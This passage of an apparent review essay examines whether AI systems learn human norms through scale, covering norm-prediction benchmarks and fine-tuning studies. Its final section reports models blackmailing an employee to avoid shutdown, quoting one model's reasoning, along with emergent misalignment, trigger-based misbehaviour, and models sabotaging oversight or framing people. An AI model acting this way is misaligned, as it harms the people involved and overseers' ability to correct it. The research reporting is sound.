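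It is also unclear how accurate the assumptions have to be. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Hong and colleagues that in some tasks, even a tiny error in the model of how people behave can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward. This is a worst case. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when behaviour does not fully determine the reward. Most methods assume a person's way of acting stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning, as a newcomer would be.

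### What people say they want

A second reply is that language models learn not only from behaviour but also from text in which people say what they want, regret and forbid. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer might conclude that the student enjoys working late at night. If the student writes to a friend, "I always think I have more time than I do", it is obvious that the student misjudged the time. This reply relies on the premises that such statements are common, that people mostly mean them and know what they want, and that a network which predicts text well will learn what they mean.

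Speech is also behaviour, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. A learner could suppose that the student wants the opposite of what students usually say they want, and that people speak in a way that hides this. To reject this, the learner must assume that people's words are usually a fair guide to their wishes. That assumption is reasonable and much simpler than a complete theory of human error. A developer can also supply it by training the model to act on what people say they want, so the model does not have to learn it from text alone.

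A harder problem is that people's statements and actions conflict. Most of the three- and four-year-olds in Smith and colleagues' sticker experiment gave away less than they said another child should. Their values might be what they said, what they did, or what they would think when they were older. Adults can be inconsistent too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions. People also disagree about which choice is rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. More text would record these disagreements in more detail, but it would not determine which answer a system should act on.

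### Teaching values with a few examples

Before today's language models, people discussed on AI safety forums whether a few examples could teach a machine human values. An early post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, criticized most proposals for needing huge numbers of labelled examples, when people learn from only a few. It called for a system that would first learn about the world from unlabelled data, then use a handful of examples to pick out the concept of "good". Developers now do something similar with pretraining and fine-tuning.

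A commenter objected with a thought experiment. Suppose someone shows a machine with superhuman engineering skills millions of good and millions of bad burritos, then asks for another good one. The machine might produce a perfect burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside, which would still resemble the good burritos more than the bad ones because none of the examples contained such a robot. The author replied that a machine might learn to avoid this if it also saw what happened to people who ate burritos. That would help with dangers people have already encountered, but the machine would still have to recognise new ones.

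Charlie Steiner took up the idea in a 2018 post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, and criticised his own approach in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019), which explains why a good prior is useful but not enough. With gestures and broken Latin, you could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses, because he already has the concept. You would have a much harder time with potassium-40, although it is physically simpler. A machine that shared our concepts could likewise learn from a few examples.

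But the hypothesis that best fits the examples will always be "the things the humans would give as examples". People sometimes give wrong examples, such as a realistic plastic strawberry in a set of real ones. A machine that learned this hypothesis would reproduce their mistakes and might prefer whatever fooled them. More examples would only make it more confident in the hypothesis. Steiner considered having the machine treat the examples as people's attempts to point to something, which would let it allow for errors. He found that the machine would then need to identify the people in the world and what they were trying to do, so it would have to understand people first.

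Pretraining on human text makes the first part of this problem much easier, since a model can learn what people mean by "strawberry" and "plastic" before anyone gives it an example. The difference between what people intend and what they approve remains, because a model trained to match people's judgments scores best by matching their mistaken ones too.

### Does more computation solve it?

The strongest general argument for scale is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which finds the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress then slows and a general method that uses much more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years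 later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later beat hand-designed methods in vision.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things. He thinks the contents of minds, including basic ideas such as objects and multiple agents, are too complicated to write down. An inborn psychology of norms is the sort of thing he would leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that human irrationality is too complicated to describe by hand, but they deny that a learner could infer it from behaviour without further assumptions.

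His examples are selective, and a historical pattern need not continue, but the argument has held up well since 2019. It requires that computation keep getting cheaper, that general methods be able to use it, and that those methods have a way to tell good results from bad ones. Such a measure was easy to find in all of his examples. A chess program wins or loses, and researchers can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. More computation then helps a system find whatever scores better, even if nobody understands how it works.

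No such measure exists for goals. If a system predicts everything people do but is wrong about what they want, its predictions will never reveal the error. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the network that predicted best learned almost nothing about people's values. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Sutton in support of their method, and their results fit his pattern. But their network learned from the true rewards, which provided a correction that behaviour alone does not.

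Defenders of scale could answer that chess programs also needed a person to tell them that the goal was to win, and that nobody thinks this refutes Sutton. They could accept a little human guidance about whose wishes to serve and leave everything else to learning. This position is reasonable, but "win the game" fully describes success in chess, whereas "do what people want" doesn't specify what to do when people are mistaken or disagree.

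Norms are easier to infer than values in this respect, because people object when someone breaks one. A system that wrongly expects guests to keep their shoes on can find out from a host's reaction, and with enough such reactions, a general method could learn what a community enforces. But people only react to mistakes they notice. If a system has misled its users into approving of something they would reject if they understood it, the users will not object, and more training on their approval will make the problem worse.

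## Tests of language models on familiar and invented norms

Tests of language models offer the most direct evidence of what a system can learn about norms through scale. The models do best on familiar norms, which people have written about for centuries, and much worse on invented norms, which are arbitrary rules that researchers make up so that no model can have read about them.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

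Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well models predict which everyday behaviours Americans consider appropriate. The human data came from a January 2023 survey of 555 Americans, who each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. The full set of 555 scenarios paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, crying and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview.

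The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.68 points, and none of the 555 people gave ratings as close to the average ratings. Three newer models did nearly as well.

| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people whose ratings were further off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
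| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

This comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average rating, while people rated how appropriate each behaviour seemed to them. Suppose three friends rate singing in the park at 3, 6 and 9. The average is 6, so two of them are off by three points, even if all three know exactly what the others think. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings are mostly estimates of a shared standard, but they suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average. People also had to answer in whole numbers, but this made little difference. When the models' estimates were rounded too, each model still beat at least 96% of people.

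The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there, which may be the most considerate way to talk during a film. People rated reading in church 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73, and two of the other models also rated it much too low. Checking one model's judgment against another's could therefore miss such errors.

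All the ratings came from one country, whose norms are probably well covered in English text. Psychologists have used scenarios of this kind since 1974, so the models' training data may include some earlier results. Even so, the study is good evidence that a model can learn a community's familiar norms from text in great detail, including rules that people seldom state.

### Moral judgments from pretraining alone

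All four models had been fine-tuned, which could have taught them some of what they knew about appropriate behaviour. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) looked for moral judgments in base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so the researchers needed a way to find out what it had learned without showing it any correct answers.

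They used an existing method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It takes a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels a few of them true or false at random. It then proposes labels for other claims and revisions to earlier ones. It scores each set of labels by the probability the model assigns to each label given all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so the search doesn't get stuck.

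Logical consistency alone is not enough to identify the right labels. If the labels for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are consistent, they stay consistent when both are reversed, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's guest could be rational or anti-rational. The method therefore relies on the usual human judgments being easier for the model to predict than their opposites, a bias the model acquired from text.

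Alizadeh and colleagues tested four models on 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a large collection of ordinary people's judgments about everyday conduct. Each model's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. The fine-tuned chat versions of the same models did worse, even when their prompts included many examples with human answers.

On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the gain from the new method depended on the kind of question. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, correctly answered 65% of questions about everyday right and wrong when simply asked, and 86% with the new method. Its score rose from about 58% to 80% on questions about duties and fairness, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant, where guessing would score about 50%.

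Nobody gave the models human labels, but people wrote all the text they learned from. The ETHICS questions have been public since 2021, so that text may have included some of them along with the answers. ETHICS also excludes questions on which its English-speaking annotators disagreed, so it leaves out many of the hard cases. Still, the results support one part of the "scale alone" view, because these models seem to have needed no labelled examples for uncontroversial cases.

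### Judgments that change with irrelevant details

A model can agree with people on average and still answer the same question differently on different occasions. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages with no moral relevance before moral questions. The passages were pleasant (such as a description of a picnic), neutral, or unpleasant (such as a description of a foul smell).

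The passages had large effects on small models. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the right action by about 30 percentage points on average. No model's probability was more than about 9 points lower after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one, so much of this drop came from adding any text at all. But the content clearly affected Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On everyday situations from Norm Bank, unpleasant passages raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage, and by 53 points compared with neutral passages.

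Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main experiments, changed its answers less than the others. In further tests on models of various sizes, Shaw and colleagues found only a weak tendency for larger ones to be steadier. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will judge the same act in the same way in every conversation. Some experiments suggest that irrelevant circumstances such as smells and noise affect people's moral behaviour too, though critics question this evidence.

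### Fifty rules that no model had read about

A model could pass all these tests without being able to learn a new norm. A visitor who had memorised every book on etiquette would do well on them, but might still fail to work out why his hosts always walked around the rug. To do that, he would need what researchers call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces and to act on them.

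*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in a small grid world. A model controls a newcomer in a café with a counter, seats and three doors. Simple programs control the five to nine other figures in the room, and everyone wears an orange, green or blue shirt. The newcomer has two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and earns 10 points for each. A hidden rule applies to everyone. Anyone can break it, but a red X then marks the offender for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for breaking it.

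There are 50 possible rules, of four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left-hand door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

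During the 200-step learning phase, the newcomer runs its errands and watches the others, one of whom doesn't know the rule and breaks it. At each step, the model writes down its current guess about the rule. Its last guess stays fixed for the test, which consists of three new episodes in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so the newcomer cannot comply by accident. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both errands without breaking the rule.

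For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two kinds of network from scratch by trial and error, for a million steps per rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| Networks trained from scratch | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both |
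| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The large models had trouble working out the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule. But they learned far more in 200 steps than the networks trained from scratch did in a million. Those networks often avoided penalties by standing still, and waited on about 55% of their steps in the café tests. The language models' earlier training evidently gave them a useful inductive bias, even for rules they could not have read about.

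For the human figure of 88%, Li and colleagues used the best result on each rule, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule. If everyone had a 40% chance of success on every rule, at least one person in a group of four would succeed 87% of the time. The 88% figure therefore shows that people can solve most of the rules, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

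### What the models learned from

Li and colleagues also examined which events improved the models' guesses. They had GPT-5.6 Sol score every guess against the true rule, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its scores. The stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the rule and receiving penalties. Guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the rule itself, less after others broke it, and hardly at all after the newcomer saw others comply. Human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, either alone or in combination with their own mistakes.

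In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, others made 173 such moves and nobody received a penalty. The model revised its guess only after it received a penalty for one of its own moves at step 96.

Those 173 moves were strong evidence against the guess. Even if the community punished only one breach in 20, the chance that all 173 would go unpunished was about 1 in 7,000. But the model's memory contained only the ten most recent steps, which would have included about 30 of the moves. A person who watched for an hour would also forget most of what they saw, but would probably remember that people kept doing the supposedly forbidden thing.

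The design may also have made other people's penalties easier for the model to miss than its own. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt stated the model's own penalties in words and its memory recorded them, while other people's penalties appeared as a red X in an image. Some of the difference between learning from its own breaches and learning from others' could therefore reflect trouble reading images. Repeating the test with everyone's penalties described in words would show how much of the difference this explains.

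The models also added rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules, and 43% of the rules it stated had no basis in the true one. In one case, it correctly described how the queue should bend but added a required exit route and several areas where nobody was allowed to stand. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomer made similar mistakes in the orchard. Extra rules can be harmless if the newcomer can obey them and still finish its errands, which may be why Claude Opus 5 had the highest score despite adding so many.

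Training on the task helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best version had practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether other people's moves broke the rule. It became much better at these exercises, and its accuracy in judging other people's moves rose from 53% to 84%. But in the full test, its success rate rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), and its guesses still hardly changed after it saw what others did. Because the experiment used one small model and produced so few successes, it is weak evidence about what fine-tuning could do for a large model.

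### A conversation with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) hid rules in conversations between three models about difficult exam questions. Two of the models, copies of OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano, were given an arbitrary rule about how to write. The third, usually Gemma 3 4B, was a newcomer that wasn't given the rule. The 48 rules included using a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words, and writing the made-up word "drendal" instead of "and".

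If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the other two share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer more questions correctly. If not, they reply "No response." The newcomer goes through 50 questions with each rule. At first it only watches the others, and over time it takes part more often.

Newcomers who could see a record of their last ten debates still rarely followed the rule, even when the newcomer was Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. One likely reason is that their prompt contained no mention of a rule, only an instruction to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage. A newcomer who took this literally might respond to silence with more arguments or friendlier language, without considering that the others were waiting for an emoji.

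Wynn and colleagues then added a second model, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's messages. They tried four designs.

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in the others' conversations.
- Infer + Edit first states the rule in words and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the others' messages with those of the newcomer that received no response.
- Theory of Mind also records what each of the others seems to believe the rule is.

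The modules helped a lot overall, but their success varied with the model and the rule. Infer + Edit followed the rule 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Rules that required adding a symbol or phrase were the easiest, averaging 61%, while rules that required using a word an exact number of times averaged only 17%. Some differences had little to do with the rule's logic. When the rule was to begin messages with a made-up word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B followed it 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 2% for "zorbax".

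Wynn and colleagues conclude that learning norms requires a "structural prior", an assumption about how a message must change to fit in. Their Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules had a strong one, because the prompts stated that a hidden convention existed and might be a required word, symbol or format. But Direct Edit, whose prompt didn't mention conventions, had the best average, at 61%. For rules like these, telling the model to write like the others was enough. The results show that a simple hint about what to pay attention to can make a large difference, but not that a model needs a built-in concept of norms.

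### Telling a rule from a quirk

Copying how the others write is a poor strategy if they also have habits that nobody enforces. In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual group members their own quirks, such as using a star symbol or the word "side". If the rule requires a lightning bolt and one member also uses stars, a careful observer can conclude that stars are optional, because the other member gets answers without them.

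The modules often missed this. Those that followed the true rule better also copied the quirks more, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case, a Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but its description of the rule also required stars, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Direct Edit's prompt told it to match the patterns it saw, so the other modules' copying is better evidence of a problem. The two modules that looked at who received answers still copied quirks, but somewhat less.

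Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside and leaving out the wrong thing means exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the group long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The modules could have kept to the rule by dropping the optional quirks, but both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly all of them. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model inside the modules, both fell by more than half.

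The researchers infer from this that the models kept copying despite the disadvantage. That is the most likely explanation, but the falling scores are indirect evidence, because sonnets and long lists in the transcripts could also have made the rule harder to find.

A test in NormGym suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other figures an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as using the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the rules but did worse on the other two, both of which banned a particular door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as queueing or giving way and missed the rule about the door.

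Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the small and medium-sized models in the debate modules, and Li and colleagues chose rules it had already mastered. A red X also shows that a particular move broke a rule, while "No response" leaves the newcomer to work out what was wrong with an entire message.

The studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a quirk. Li and colleagues checked whether the newcomer still succeeded, which it could do while also copying a quirk. For example, it could pause after every move without breaking a rule about doors. Their result shows that a strong model can usually find the real rule despite a distracting habit, but not that it ignores the habit. Claude Opus 5's surplus rules suggest that even strong models include more rules than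 they should.

Models also follow a group in simpler experiments. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes one in which a prompt shows several participants giving the same wrong answer. Models often switch to that answer, even on questions they answer correctly when alone. They might be treating the others as better informed or responding to social pressure. In a second experiment, the questions had no correct answer, and five of six models conformed more when the prompt made their vote public or otherwise gave it social consequences. These five models are at least sensitive to how others might react. Anagnou and Salge point out that neither result shows a norm among the models, because the other participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish anyone.

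### How this compares with children

No child has taken either test, and the experiments with children measured different things, so comparisons can only be rough. Children appear to need less evidence than the models do. Three-year-olds treated a single action as a rule even though nobody had approved or disapproved of anything, while the models in NormGym learned almost nothing from examples of people complying.

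But a model in NormGym had to find the right rule among many possibilities, while the children did not have to identify a real rule. A three-year-old in the café might decide on a rule within seconds and be wrong. Preschoolers and Claude Opus 5 both tend to infer rules that don't exist, though Li and colleagues encouraged this in the model by asking it to guess the rule at every step.

That request also hinted to the models that there was a rule to find. Nobody told the children in Schmidt and colleagues' 2011 experiment to look for one, although the warm-ups may have suggested it. The debate newcomer that had only a memory of past discussions was in a position closer to the children's, and it failed. This is some evidence that children are more ready than models to suspect a rule without being prompted. However, most of the children's protests came after a clear demonstration with a few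 objects, while the newcomer had to notice one feature of long messages about exam questions.

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models in their experiment with children, who copy useless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models did not seem to adjust like this. But the children only had to decide whether a useless action was worth copying, while the models had to find a hidden rule, answer a difficult question and stay within a word limit, all in the same message. It would be fairer to give children and models the same short task, with one useful step, one enforced step and one personal habit, and then increase the disadvantage of copying the habit.

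### Small and large models

Part of the gap between the small and large models in NormGym has nothing to do with norms. Llama 3.2 11B completed only 3% of its errands, so it would have failed whatever the rule was. Ministral 3 8B is more informative because it completed half of its errands, yet it completed both errands without a breach in only 3.3% of episodes. The large models also differ from the small ones in their training data and fine-tuning, so size alone may not explain their advantage.

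Comparisons within one family of models have fewer confounds. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 12 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on ETHICS with Alizadeh and colleagues' method. On Norm Bank, however, Mistral 7B, from another developer, did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B. In the debates, modules that used Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for the two smaller models. When the rule was about an exact count, Gemma 4 31B followed it only 28% of the time.

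The stronger model also doesn't do better on every kind of rule. In the NormGym café, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of episodes with queueing rules and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 21%. With rules about who gets which seat, door or space, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48% and Claude Opus 5 in 30%. If scale produced one general ability to learn norms, we would expect the ranking to be more consistent across rules. These scores probably depend on several abilities, such as tracking positions, remembering events and testing a guess against them.

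Wynn and colleagues write that the problem they found is not merely the result of insufficient prompting or scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their modules ran on small and medium-sized models, the larger of these did much better, and the newcomer that relied on memory was given a prompt with no mention of a rule. However, their better modules also copied more quirks, so getting better at following rules may not bring better judgment about which behaviour matters.

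Defenders of "scale alone" can point out that Claude Opus 5 learned about half of NormGym's situations well enough to succeed, with no norm-specific mechanism except an instruction to keep guessing the rule. Developers have since released stronger models, so 55.3% may well understate what the best systems can now do. Opponents can reply that models that predict familiar norms well still made poor use of what other people did in front of them. Researchers could test whether further scale fixes this by running newer models with everyone's penalties described in words and comparing them with the average person instead of the best. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model follows the norms it has learned when no penalty depends on it.

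## Training studies and the difference between knowing a norm and caring about it

In one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, an AI model works as a company's email agent. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle calls off the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one that did. The model noted that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because its goal was to serve American interests, which it could not do once shut down.

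This model knew the norm well enough to name it. A system knows a norm if it can tell what the norm requires or forbids. It cares about the norm if the norm guides what it does, even when breaking it would serve one of the system's other goals. Caring in this sense refers only to conduct, not to feelings.

A system can know a norm without caring about it, because the same knowledge is useful for breaking it. A con artist needs a better sense of what makes people trust a stranger than most honest people do. The children in Boston who said they should share half their stickers kept most of them. Fine-tuning in NormGym made a small model much better at spotting other people's breaches than at running its errands without breaking norms itself, although that gap could also reflect a lack of skill.

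Good conduct doesn't prove that a system cares about a norm either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, because Anthropic had trained it on many similar scenarios. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. A better test of caring is an unfamiliar situation in which breaking the norm would benefit the system.

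### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

A little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "emergent misalignment". They found it by accident and first reported it in February 2025.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment to warn the user. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time for new programming requests. But it also produced claims that AI should enslave humans, violent or illegal advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. On a set of open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.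 Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make models broadly malicious, so programming as such was not responsible. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly malicious either. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also did not have this effect when the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, not just on their content.

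The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, unlike those trained to comply. A model has to recognise such requests as harmful to refuse them selectively, so the fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models used their knowledge of norms more than the knowledge itself.

The effect also appeared with data that contained no advice or code. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. Its continuations included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists. The resulting models gave some misaligned answers, mainly to questions formatted like the training data. In another experiment, a model behaved badly only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

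More capable models were more susceptible. Misaligned answers were almost absent in weaker models but rose to about 50% in OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1. This supports the "scale alone" claim that a little fine-tuning instils a disposition more easily in larger models, although the disposition here was unwanted.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

At least two hypotheses explain the 6,000 answers, that the assistant writes flawed code and that it harms whoever it talks to. Every request was for code, and both hypotheses predict a flawed program in reply, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them are the same as before fine-tuning. The size principle doesn't favour the narrower hypothesis here, because the researchers chose the requests and only the answers depended on the assistant.

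If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, an ordinary helpful assistant would write it too, so the answer is no longer evidence of malice. This would explain the result of the control experiment. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and does not calculate such odds, but the comparison shows why the outcome can depend on the biases a model has before fine-tuning.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

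In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to certain kinds of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad answers. They strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

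Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and saw the models' behavior change as a result.

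Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding bad advice instead of showing examples of it. A reward is only a number and doesn't describe a villain, yet the models became broadly misaligned. Some mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. The researchers infer that the training may be drawing on something the model already represents.

Emergent misalignment probably comes from pretraining, since Wang and colleagues found it in models without safety training and Betley and colleagues found it in a base model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to persona features in four open models. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously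 well-behaved models.

But the effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues' models learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on wrong answers written by people produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the striking results come from data written by other AI models.

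### How easily training reverses the change

If fine-tuning shifts a model towards a general character, good answers on almost any subject should be evidence against a bad character. Suppose a malicious assistant would give a sound answer half the time (an invented figure) and a well-meaning one always would. Ten sound answers in a row would then favour the well-meaning character by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Harmless examples from an unrelated subject also helped.

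But a rapid recovery can be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared.

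Rao and colleagues' study makes claims of a quick and lasting fix for emergent misalignment less convincing when the good and bad examples also differ in style. It does not directly refute Wang and colleagues' result with 200 examples, because the two studies used different models and data. Rao and colleagues also reproduced the original effect, so their study does not show that emergent misalignment is an illusion.

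### What a child and a model generalise

A three-year-old who sees one person use an object may conclude that everyone should use it that way. Like the model trained on insecure code, the child generalises broadly from evidence that fits a narrower generalisation equally well. But the child's generalisation extends to other people and stays with the same kind of action, whereas the model's extends to many kinds of action.

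The children who watched the slideshow about Neighborhood X are a closer parallel. They generalised from some inconsiderate acts to others by judging what the residents were like, and the features in Wang and colleagues' study similarly seem to represent kinds of character. But the children kept their own views of what was OK and only became less generous towards those residents, whereas the model's own behaviour came to match the bad character.

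Three-year-olds also apply a game's rules only within the game. A learner that likewise treated writing flawed code as a rule of one activity would have kept behaving well elsewhere. A bias like a child's might help an AI system in this way, though no experiment described here has tested whether giving a model such a bias would prevent emergent misalignment.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a similar risk. If the model were taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when that isn't in the person's interest, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Anthropic therefore prefers good judgment to strict rules in most cases, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It accepts firm rules where mistakes would be severe or where people might try to manipulate the model.

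### Training on reasons as well as rules

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

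The two companies describe the motive they want somewhat differently. Anthropic hopes for "genuine care and ethical motivation", while OpenAI starts from faithfulness to what people intend. Neither company's document shows what its models actually care about. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is still exploring ways to teach the values and will share results later. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

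Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Obvious cases are also weak evidence about which principle a learner should infer, since many principles lead to the same answer.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on good behaviour alone with training that also gave reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of fine-tuning.

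| Fine-tuning | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None of the training below | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the training with reasons | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

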